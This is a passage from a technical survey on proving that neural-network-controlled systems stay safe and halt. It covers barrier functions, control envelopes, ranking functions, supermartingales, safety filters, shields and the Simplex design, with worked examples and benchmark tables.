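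Li and colleagues warn that counterexample-guided training often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce a model that is hard to verify. They prefer certified training. On a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, it produced a system that was five times faster to verify.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate check. At each training step, their program bounds B over whole sets of states and computes a loss from those bounds, with one part for each condition. The first part is positive unless the lower bound on B over the unsafe states is above zero. The second is positive unless the upper bound over the starting states is at most zero. The third concerns the boundary, which is harder to handle because it moves whenever the weights change. The program splits the state space, discards the pieces where B provably cannot be zero, and bounds the rate of change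 of B on the rest. If the total loss reaches zero, the bounds prove all three conditions and training can stop. A loss above zero is inconclusive because the bounds may be too loose.

### Verifying neural barrier functions

Until recently, the check in step 2 was the main bottleneck. Many methods gave the exact conditions to an SMT solver. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that these solvers scale poorly to deep networks because the work grows exponentially.

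Vertovec and colleagues used linear bounds instead. The continuous-time condition contains both B and its gradient, so they extended the usual backward bounds to cover gradients. They also enclosed the plant's equations between linear functions. Their program divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and tries to prove or refute the condition on each one. If it can do neither, it splits the triangle across its longest edge and tries again on each part.

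They tested this on six systems with two to four state variables and compared it with the SMT solver dReal on the same networks. All six proofs succeeded on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time with linear bounds | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | ran out of time |
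| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | ran out of time |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

In the two cases that dReal finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. The slowest and fastest proofs involved networks of the same size, but the slowest needed about 2,000 times as many regions. Difficulty therefore depends heavily on the plant and on how close the condition comes to failing, not just on network size.

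One of the systems, called Darboux, has only two state variables and simple polynomial equations. Earlier work reported that it has no polynomial barrier function below degree six of the kind that standard optimisation methods search for. The neural barrier function passed the check.

However, none of the six systems contains a neural controller. Four have fixed equations with nothing to control. For the other two, one of which is a cart-pole, the task is only to show that a suitable action exists. The cart-pole proof shows that a force of at most 10 newtons can keep the cart within its limits. This is a weaker result than the verification competition's cart-pole benchmark requires, where a particular network has to balance the pole.

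### Proving the physics once

With a neural controller in the loop, the certificate's conditions involve the controller, the plant and the certificate all at once. VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separates the physics from the network. It has four steps:

1. Write down a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state.
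2. Prove that any controller that always obeys the envelope keeps the plant safe for ever. The proof uses an invariant set.
3. Turn the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the chosen action.
4. Check that the network's action satisfies the formula for every state in the invariant set.

Steps 1 and 2 use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each line of the proof. Step 4 concerns a single pass through the network, so a network verifier can do it without a model of the plant.

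For the running example, the envelope could permit every action u with |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. The disturbance adds at most 0.1, so any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the next state in [-1, 1]. The network π stays within the envelope if |1.2x + π(x)| ≤ 0.9 whenever |x| ≤ 1. It passes this check because the left side is 0.5|x|, which is at most 0.5. After retraining, only this check needs repeating.

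Teuber and colleagues prove by induction that the envelope's safety result carries over to the system controlled by the network. If the state is in the invariant set, the network chooses a permitted action, and the envelope's proof guarantees that the plant stays safe and returns to the invariant set. Sirman and colleagues similarly divide their proof about antibiotic doses into one part for the network and a separate formal proof for the loop.

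In the cruise control case study, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The invariant set contains the states in which the gap is positive and at least v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to brake, where v is the relative speed and B is the strongest braking. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other acceleration only if the cars cannot touch before the latest time the next decision can come and the gap will still be long enough to brake at that time.

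Formulas like this contain squares and many alternatives, which standard network verifiers don't accept. The second half of the method, an algorithm called Mosaic, breaks them into approximate linear queries that an ordinary verifier can handle. The approximation can produce false alarms, so Mosaic then checks each counterexample region exactly. A ReLU network is a linear function within such a region, so the exact solver handles only a few input variables instead of the whole network. For one aircraft problem, rewriting the formula in the obvious way could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

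| Case study | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, first network | unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs | 87 s |
| Cruise control, after retraining | safe except at very short distances | 124 s |
| Aircraft, after the advice "do not climb" | safe | 0.35 h |
| Aircraft, after the advice "do not descend" | safe | 0.28 h |
| Aircraft, after any of six other advisories | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |
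| Zeppelin in gusty wind | potentially unsafe in large parts of the state space | 4.1 h |

The cruise control network has four layers of 64 neurons. Its failures included real crashes, so the team retrained it with about 13% of the runs starting in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds of retraining, it was safe except when the gap was below 0.08, in a range of up to 100, and an emergency brake can cover those cases.

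They also tried four tools that compute reachable sets step by step. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the system is safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those tools are designed for fixed-time proofs, but it shows how much computation the separate proof about the physics saves.

The aircraft networks advise pilots to climb or descend, and each has six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues reused a published envelope for this problem and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. For the six unsafe cases, they listed every region that contains a failure, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per case. In one failure, the network first advises the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs of safety hold only when the other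 aircraft flies level. When it climbs or descends, a partial search found failures even after the advice "do not climb" and "do not descend". The analysis also leaves out the advice that no action is needed.

The zeppelin network had flown for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Training and testing had both used uniformly random gusts, which almost never produce the sequences that cause trouble. Verification covers every allowed sequence of gusts, however unlikely.

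The largest network in these studies has 270 neurons, which is tiny by current standards. Teuber and colleagues report, though, that earlier proofs covering all time in similar settings handled networks of no more than 30 neurons. The method also requires someone to supply an envelope and prove it safe. Control engineers have done this for cars and aircraft, but many plants have no such result to reuse.

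Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, wrote a new proof for a car on a single motorway lane with another car ahead or behind. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. They checked two trained networks against it and found numerous counterexamples in both, partly because the training simulator did not match the specification that the networks were meant to satisfy.

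### When no certificate turns up

A counterexample to a certificate refutes that certificate, but the system may still be safe. In the running example, [-0.15, 0.15] is not invariant, yet the state never leaves [-1, 1]. Similarly, a network that breaks its envelope may do so only in states that no real run reaches, or the forbidden action it chooses may be harmless. To show that the first cruise control network was dangerous, Teuber and colleagues simulated runs from the regions they had found until one ended in a crash.

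Every safe discrete-time system has an invariant set that proves it safe, namely the set of all states it can reach. But there may be no formula of the chosen kind that describes that set or any other suitable one. For example, a search limited to polynomials of degree four would fail on the Darboux system however long it ran. When a search fails, engineers can try a richer family of certificates, a tighter verifier or a different controller.

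No search for certificates can succeed on every safe system, because any family of checkable certificates leaves out some safe loops. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that reachability is undecidable for loops with a ReLU network, even with a single starting state. Suppose that every safe loop of this kind had a certificate that a program could find by going through a list and checking each entry. The program could then alternate between checking the next certificate and simulating one more step of the loop. It would eventually find a certificate if the loop was safe or reach an unsafe state if it wasn't, so it would decide reachability, which contradicts the proof.

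## Proving that the system halts

An invariant set keeps the state within bounds but does not make the system stop. To prove that the system halts, engineers look for a quantity that has a lower limit and drops by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system stops.

### Ranking functions

Let S be the stopped set, or *target*. A *ranking function* for S is a function V of the state that meets two conditions:

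- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- For some fixed ε > 0, V(x') ≤ V(x) - ε for every state x outside S and every allowed disturbance.

This forces the system to halt. Suppose a run has taken n steps, each from a state outside S. Each step lowered V by at least ε, so V is now at most V(x₀) - nε, where x₀ is the starting state. V cannot be negative, so n is at most V(x₀)/ε. Every run therefore enters S within V(x₀)/ε steps. As with an invariant set, the check covers a single step, but here it also limits how many steps a run can take before reaching S.

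Without disturbance, the running example is x' = 0.5x, with the target [-0.1, 0.1] and V(x) = |x|. Outside the target, each step halves |x|, which reduces it by more than 0.05. Since V starts at 1 or less, the state enters the target within 1/0.05 = 20 steps. V only has to fall from 1 to 0.1, which lowers the limit to 0.9/0.05 = 18 steps.

The system actually needs at most 4 steps, since the run from x = 1 goes through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.0625. The limit of 18 is loose because it is calculated as if every step reduced |x| by only 0.05, when the first step reduces it by 0.5. A better ranking function is V(x) = log₂(20|x|), with negative values replaced by zero. Each step outside the target halves |x|, which lowers V by exactly 1. V starts at 4.32 or less, so the state enters the target within 4 steps.

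If a loop without disturbance reaches its target from every state, the number of steps left is a ranking function. For a program with a step counter, this is the number left on the counter. For other systems, it may have no simple formula. Because halting is undecidable, no algorithm can find a checkable ranking function for every loop that halts.

### Why convergence is not enough

A Lyapunov function also falls at every step, but the falls can keep getting smaller. In the running example, |x| falls by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and no finite number of these falls adds up to 1, so x approaches zero without ever reaching it.

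A stability proof can still prove that the system halts if the target is a small region around the resting point. Suppose the plant, the controller and V are continuous, and the states on or outside the edge of the region form a closed and bounded set. The amount by which V falls is then continuous and positive everywhere on that set, so it has a positive minimum, which can serve as ε. The argument fails if the target is the resting point alone, because the fall can be arbitrarily small at states close to that point.

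Software that checks Lyapunov functions often proves this kind of halt anyway. V does not fall at the resting point itself, so a verifier cannot prove a strict decrease there. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. One of their sample programs checks that

V(x') < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001

This proves that V eventually drops to 0.00002 or less, provided the state stays in the region that the verifier checked. It does not prove convergence to the resting point, because it guarantees a fall in V only while V is above 0.00001. Above 0.00002, V falls by more than 0.000001 per step, so starting from V = 1 it reaches 0.00002 within about a million steps. Using the 10% reduction instead lowers that limit to 110 steps.

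### Staying in the target

A ranking function places no condition on states inside the target. Suppose we change the example so that any state in [-0.1, 0.1] jumps to 1. V(x) = |x| still falls by more than 0.05 everywhere outside the target, so the proof that the system enters the target still works. But the run now cycles through 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 forever. To prove that the system halts, engineers must also show that the target is invariant.

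Disturbances can keep the state from reaching the target or from staying in it. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the state can stay at 0.2 forever, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The claim that the system halts in [-0.1, 0.1] is therefore false, although the state still never leaves [-1, 1]. A state already in the target can also leave it, so [-0.1, 0.1] is not invariant under this disturbance.

Widening the target to [-0.2, 0.2] makes it invariant, but a run can still fail to reach it. If the disturbance is always 0.1, a run that starts at x = 1 halves its distance to 0.2 at every step and never reaches it.

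The proof succeeds for the target [-0.25, 0.25]. Outside it, |x| falls each step by at least 0.5|x| - 0.1, which is more than 0.025, so V(x) = |x| is a ranking function and the system reaches the target within 30 steps. The slowest run goes 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and arrives at step 4. From any state inside the target, the next state has magnitude at most 0.225, so the system stays there.

| Target | Largest disturbance | Every run enters | Invariant | Halts |
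|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-0.1, 0.1] | 0 | yes, within 4 steps | yes | yes |
| [-0.1, 0.1] | 0.1 | no | no | no |
| [-0.2, 0.2] | 0.1 | no | yes | no |
| [-0.25, 0.25] | 0.1 | yes, within 4 steps | yes | yes |

With this controller, the disturbance thus sets a minimum size for the stopped set. Any band wider than ±0.2 will do, and the narrower ones take only a little longer to reach. For instance, the state enters ±0.201 within 10 steps. To stop within ±0.1, engineers would have to reduce the disturbance or change the controller. With u = -1.2x, for example, the loop becomes x' = w, so the state is within ±0.1 after one step and stays there.

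### Halting without leaving the bounds

A *reach-while-avoid* property requires the state to enter the target without passing through an unsafe state on the way. A single function V ≥ 0 can prove both parts if, for some level ρ:

- V(x) ≤ ρ for every starting state.
- V(x) > ρ for every unsafe state.
- V(x') ≤ V(x) - ε for every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ ρ, whatever the disturbance.

V starts at or below ρ and decreases until the state enters the target, so the state cannot be unsafe before then. In the running example with disturbance, V(x) = |x| with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.025 proves that every run reaches [-0.25, 0.25] without leaving [-1, 1]. If the target is also invariant and contains no unsafe states, the system halts safely.

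Engineers can also use two functions, a Lyapunov function for arrival and a barrier function for safety. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train neural networks to serve as these functions for teams of robots and lines of vehicles. A single certificate for a whole fleet would have very many inputs, so they use decentralised certificates that depend on each vehicle's neighbours, which can change as the vehicles move. Their arrival guarantee is exponential stability, which means the distance to the goal shrinks at least exponentially. This proves that the vehicles enter any region around the goal in finite time, but not that they reach the exact goal.

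If a search for a certificate fails, the property may be false or the conditions may be too strict. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) rules out overly strict conditions for discrete-time plants without random disturbances. It gives conditions that some function satisfies whenever the property holds, though a program still has to find that function. The paper derives these conditions by turning the problem into an equivalent one about a random system.

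### Other properties of infinite runs

Halting is an *ω-regular* property, meaning a property of infinite runs that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. Other examples are "the robot returns to its charger again and again" and "a stop follows every alarm". To prove such a property, engineers usually build this machine, called an *automaton*, and treat its memory as part of the system's state. The certificate's value must then decrease at particular states of the automaton.

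The condition for halting can be stated without an automaton. V must be at least zero, never rise, and fall by at least ε at every step that starts outside S. The state can then be outside S for at most V(x₀)/ε steps in total, so from some step onwards it stays in S.

This version works even if S is not invariant. For example, a car coasting over a hill may slow to walking pace near the top and then speed up again on the way down. Its total energy never rises, and friction removes at least a fixed amount per second whenever the car is moving faster than walking pace, so the total time it spends above that speed is limited. But the proof doesn't bound when the car slows down for the last time, because it could linger at the top for any length of time before rolling on.

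In *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) use closure certificates to verify systems with neural controllers. A closure certificate is a function of two states instead of one, and it describes which states the system could later reach from which others. They tested a prototype on several common control benchmarks, with and without random noise.

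### Random disturbances

All these conditions cover the worst possible disturbances. In the running example, the state stays at 0.2 only if the disturbance w is exactly 0.1 at every step. This has probability zero if w is random and every value between -0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely.

A *ranking supermartingale* is a ranking function V for random systems. It is never negative, and outside the target it falls by at least ε per step on average, though it may rise on a particular step. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea from the analysis of programs that make random choices. It shows that if such a function exists, the state enters the target with probability 1, taking at most V(x₀)/ε steps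 on average from the starting state x₀.

In the example, V(x) = |x| is a ranking supermartingale for the target [-0.1, 0.1]. V falls least on average near the edge of the target, where |x| goes from 0.1 to an average of 0.0625. Therefore ε = 0.0375, and the average time to enter the target is at most 1/0.0375, or about 27 steps. The worst-case analysis showed that some runs never enter this target, but their total probability is zero.

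The system still does not halt in the target, because from x = 0.1, a quarter of the possible disturbances push the state back out. Lechner and colleagues assume that the target is invariant, so engineers have to prove invariance separately.

### Almost surely and in a known time

An event with probability 1 happens *almost surely*. Knowing only that a system halts almost surely, we can't say how long it will take. Suppose a program starts a counter at 1, then repeatedly tosses a fair coin and adds or subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero. It halts almost surely, but its average running time is infinite, and about one run in 1,250 is still going after a million tosses. No ranking supermartingale exists for this program, because its existence would imply that the average is finite.

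A finite average does not give a strict deadline either, since individual runs can take much longer. Lechner and colleagues give two upper bounds on the chance of a long run. The first always applies. It limits the chance of needing t steps or more to at most V(x₀)/(εt), which in the example is 2.7% for 1,000 steps and 0.27% for 10,000. The second applies when the state can move only a limited distance per step, and it shrinks exponentially with t. It is weaker at 1,000 steps, at 19%, but falls to about 3 in 100 million at 10,000.

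These results require a known probability distribution for the disturbances. Engineers who have only recorded data cannot rule out a very rare event that traps the system forever. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify almost-sure arrival in general. The paper studies Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Certification becomes possible if engineers know a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. If that bound is 1%, for example, the chance of missing a particular possible outcome in 1,000 trials of an action is at most about 1 in 23,000.

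Supermartingales can also prove other ω-regular properties. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificates for these properties, which prove that a property holds almost surely. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended them to probabilities below 1. The automatic search methods in both papers work only for systems that polynomials can describe, which excludes most neural controllers.

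### Halting with probability at least p

Sometimes a random disturbance can push the system into an unsafe state, so engineers can prove only that it arrives safely with some probability p. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a certificate for this, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. It is a function V ≥ 0 such that:

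- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 - p) for every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average from every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 - p).

With p = 95%, V starts at 1 or less and is at least 20 in every unsafe state. The chance that V ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, stopping each run when V reached 20 would give an average V above 1, which is impossible because V never rises on average. Because V keeps falling by ε on average, with probability 1 a run eventually either reaches the target or has V reach 20. A run therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 95%.

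The probability p applies to each starting state and to the whole run. A guarantee of 99.99% per step would be far weaker, since over 10,000 steps it would allow the chance of success to drop to 37%. The chance of failure is at most 1 - p and may be much smaller. The guarantee depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. It also ends when the state first enters the target, so a halt again requires a separate proof that the target is invariant. The method cannot prove p = 100% when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 - p) would be infinite.

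### Learning the certificates

Researchers usually train a neural network to be the supermartingale and correct it with counterexamples, as with neural barrier functions. The check is harder because it involves averaging over random disturbances. Sampling can only estimate that average, so Lechner and colleagues divide the disturbances into small cells, bound V on each cell and weight each bound by that cell's probability. They check a slightly stricter condition at the points of a grid, then cover the states in between by limiting how steeply the functions can change.

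Lechner and colleagues proved almost-sure arrival for two systems with two state variables each, one of them a pendulum. Žikelić and colleagues then used reach-avoid supermartingales to prove reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-variable system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision avoidance task. A simpler approach, which proves arrival first and then works out the safety probability, reached only 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two and failed on the third.

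Higher probabilities require a steeper V. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so the grid must be extremely fine. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one case they worked out, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction. They also compute tighter limits on how steep the networks are.

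The table shows the highest probability each method proved, up to the maximum tested of 99.9999%. A probability counts as proved if at least eight of ten attempts succeeded, each within 30 minutes. The times are averages.

| Task | State variables | Earlier method | With logarithms and tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9%, 699 s | 99.9999%, 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999%, 175 s |
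| Pendulum | 2 | 80%, 721 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80%, 252 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999%, 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99%, 400 s |

The method improves greatly on the earlier one, but it still handles only very small systems. On a task with four state variables, it proved a probability of 99.99% in five of ten attempts, with a limit of 90 minutes. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and taking logarithms doesn't change that.

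These success rates also depend on letting the training program change the controller. The program adjusts the controller and the certificate together, so the controller it verifies may differ from the one it received. Žikelić and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting from three poorly trained controllers. The program verified none of them unchanged. When allowed to adjust them, it proved 96.7% for the simple system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. These failures do not show that the original controllers were unsafe because, as *VeRecycle* (2025) notes, a search that runs out of time is inconclusive.

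*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains the two networks together, for plants that change continuously under random noise. According to the paper, existing controllers often cannot guarantee a high probability of safe arrival, and engineers retrain them repeatedly without knowing what to improve. Joint training uses the certificate's conditions to guide the changes.

### Ranking functions for ordinary programs

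Ranking functions were a standard way to prove that programs terminate long before anyone applied them to neural controllers. Neural networks can help here too, as the certificate. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, give the example of a loop that adds 1 to x for as long as x < y or x < z. It always ends, because x eventually catches up with both. But y - x alone is not a ranking function, since it keeps falling below zero if z is much larger than y, and no other linear formula works either. The function

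V(x, y, z) = ReLU(y - x) + ReLU(z - x)

does work. It is never negative, and it falls by at least 1 each time round the loop. It is also a neural network with two hidden neurons.

The tool νTerm runs a program on sample inputs and trains a small network so that its output falls on every pass through a loop. The network's design keeps its output from going below zero. An SMT solver then checks that the output falls for every possible input, not just the sampled ones. The table shows how many programs νTerm and three established tools proved to terminate, with a limit of 60 seconds per program. The figures for νTerm are averages over five runs.

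| Tool | 110 programs from existing collections | 14 programs written for the study |
|---|---|---|
| νTerm | 84.2 (77%) | 13 (93%) |
| AProVE | 98 (89%) | 3 (21%) |
| Ultimate | 95 (86%) | 1 (7%) |
| DynamiTe | 77 (70%) | 7 (50%) |

Two of the older tools did better than νTerm on the existing programs. νTerm's advantage comes from the 14 programs that the team wrote to include features it handles well, such as conditions joined by "or". The test was also fairly easy, because it excluded programs that never terminate, contain function calls, or have more than two nested loops.

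νTerm's networks for these results had only seven neurons, and adding more brought little benefit. Most of the weaknesses that the team describes come from the data or the check. A loop that counts to ten million takes too long to record, and one that usually ends after a single pass gives the network almost nothing to learn from. If two variables always have the same value, the network may use either, but the solver cannot confirm the result unless it knows that they are equal.

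Large language models can also suggest ranking functions, as in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026). A separate checker can test each suggestion and reject the wrong ones. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) instead uses language models to predict whether programs terminate, but a correct prediction is not a proof.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports how well current tools handled ordinary code in the 2026 software verification competition. The competition included 2,146 termination tasks in C, and tools had up to 15 minutes of processor time for each. A tool solved a task by correctly reporting either that the program always terminates or that it can run for ever.

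| Tool | Solved | Share | Terminating programs reported as non-terminating | Non-terminating programs reported as terminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| AProVE | 1,011 | 47% | 0 | 0 |

PROTON gave the right answer for another 162 programs, but received no credit because no checking tool confirmed its evidence that they can run for ever. For programs that do terminate, the organisers only compared the answers with the known ones, because few tools can yet check evidence of termination. A "terminates" result in this table is therefore correct, but a second program may not have checked it.

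The competition covers thousands of programs, whereas the studies of learned supermartingales cover a few systems with two to four state variables. This may be partly because people write most loops intending them to terminate. Giacobbe and colleagues suspect that programmers avoid loops whose termination depends on many variables, which would explain why seven neurons are usually enough. A trained controller lacks this simple structure unless its training rewards it, and its certificate must also hold for continuous states and under disturbances.

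## Safety filters, fallback controllers and step limits

The methods so far all examine the trained network, which restricts them to small networks. Engineers can instead put a small program, called a *safety filter*, between the network and the plant. The filter checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that it cannot show to be safe. The proof then covers only the filter and the plant, so it holds for a network of any size, even after retraining.

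### Clamping the output

The simplest filter is a *clamp*, which compares the action with two fixed limits at run time and cuts it off at those limits. The theorem is that the action never leaves the range between them.

Whether the state also stays in bounds depends on the plant. If the plant were x' = 0.5x + u + w, a clamp at ±0.4 would keep the state in [-1, 1] for any network, because 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. In the running example, x' = 1.2x + u + w, the state grows on its own, and no fixed clamp can guarantee that it stays there. The action must be -0.3 or lower at x = 1 and 0.3 or higher at x = -1, so the limits have to change with the state.

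Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, limit the speed of a rover that a neural network drives along a corridor. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles ahead and to each side. Far from obstacles, the rover follows the network's commands. As it gets closer, a separate program caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops it until a human operator confirms it can continue.

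The team tested the limits by driving the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds, the interval between scans. They also imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's output. The rover still finished the course, and the program cut its speed in the bends.

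These results come from tests rather than proofs. The team chose the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. They also kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a narrow corridor, and relied on the network never commanding more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack broke that assumption, although the rover did not crash.

### Checking the next state

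A better filter for the running example uses the envelope from the VerSAILLE method, |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. VerSAILLE requires a proof in advance that the network obeys the envelope in every state, while the filter only checks that the proposed action satisfies it in the current state, which takes one multiplication and one addition. If the action fails, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

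| State x | Network's action | 1.2x + u | Action after the filter | Highest possible next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.28 | -0.18 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | -0.3 | 1 |

The filtered action always satisfies the envelope, so by the earlier proof, a state that starts in [-1, 1] stays there forever, whatever the network outputs.

The proof assumes that the plant follows its equation, that x is measured accurately and that the actuator can supply at least 0.3, the smallest limit for which [-1, 1] is control invariant. With a weaker actuator, no filter can keep the state in bounds.

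Engineers can build such a filter from any control barrier function h. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives the usual form for a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the allowed action u closest to the network's action, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ -γh(x).

The state then never leaves the set where h(x) ≥ 0, provided it starts there, the model and barrier function are correct, and some allowed action always satisfies the constraint. The controller's timing must also match the timing assumed in the proof. According to the survey, a continuous-time guarantee does not automatically carry over to a controller that acts at intervals or after a delay.

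The constant γ in the discrete-time constraint h(x') ≥ (1 - γ)h(x) sets how early the filter intervenes. For the running example with h(x) = 1 - |x|, setting γ = 1 gives the envelope above, while γ = 0.5 gives |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.4 + 0.5|x|. If the network outputs zero, the filter starts correcting it when |x| passes 0.75 with γ = 1, or about 0.57 with γ = 0.5. Both settings need an actuator that can supply 0.3.

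Limits on position are harder to enforce when the controller sets forces, because a force changes the speed first and the position only later. The barrier function must therefore relate position to speed, as in the earlier example of the car that is too close to stop in time.

### Filters with learned barrier functions

For many robots, nobody has a usable equation for the plant or a formula for the unsafe states. Engineers can learn both from data, but the theorem then covers much less.

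*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a learned plant model and a learned barrier function. Its filter treats the actuator limits as fixed but can relax the barrier constraint when the two conflict, so it always finds an action. The paper proves that the commands stay within the actuator limits, but not that the robot avoids collisions. In a racing task, the filter removed every unsafe episode without lowering the success rate, and it ran more than 100 times a second on one processor core. The paper does not show that the filter works on hardware.

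*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) filters a robot controller that works directly from camera images. The researchers trained the controller on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and without a filter it stayed safe in only 41% of runs. A barrier function trained to change smoothly made corrections that were on average 45% smaller than those of a simpler filter, which does nothing until the robot is close to danger and then takes over completely. A barrier function trained without this smoothness made them 13% smaller. Smaller corrections interfere less with the robot's task, but the evidence that the robot stays safe is again experimental.

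### Shields

A *shield* is a filter for a system with a finite number of states and actions. Before the system runs, an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state and stores the result, so the run-time check is a table lookup. *Preemptive* shields give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, and *post-posed* shields correct any unsafe action it chooses.

A plant with continuous states first needs an *abstraction*, which groups the states into cells. Suppose the actuator in the running example has three settings, -0.3, 0 and 0.3. The table shows the largest size the next state can have from anywhere in each cell under each setting. The shield forbids every action for which this size exceeds 1.

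| Cell | Action -0.3 | Action 0 | Action 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3, forbidden |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.3, forbidden | 1.6, forbidden |

The negative cells mirror these. Any controller that takes only permitted actions keeps the system in [-1, 1] forever. The proof requires the shield to be *non-blocking*, meaning that the starting state has a permitted action and every permitted action leads only to states that also have one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this condition formally.

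Larger cells make the table shorter but the shield stricter. With a single cell from 0 to 1, the shield would allow only the action -0.3. The abstraction must also include everything the real plant can do. *Physical AI* describes this as difficult for robots that handle objects, because contact forces are hard to model.

If the plant is random, a shield can allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In one test, an agent had to learn to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it broke this rule only a few times during training. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept sliding into the lava.

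*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each run a total risk allowance, because small risks can add up even when every action stays below a threshold. The shield treats the remaining allowance as part of the state, and the controller may choose an action at random only if the average risk that follows is within that allowance. The paper proves that any controller whose choices depend only on this extended state keeps the risk of the whole run within the total allowance, provided the probabilities for the plant's behaviour are known.

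### The Simplex design

Simplex uses a second controller instead of correcting individual actions. Engineers first proposed it for testing new and complex controllers safely. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller and a monitor. The monitor switches to the fallback when the high-performance controller's actions may be unsafe, and back again once the system is safe and stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback does not have to do the network's job. It only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it can be simple enough to verify.

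The theorem uses an invariant set R. Every state in R is within the limits, and the plant cannot leave R while the fallback controls it. The monitor lets the network's action through only if the next state will be in R whatever the disturbance, and otherwise uses the fallback's action. If the plant starts in R, it therefore stays in R. The proof that the fallback keeps the plant in R must use the actuator's real limits.

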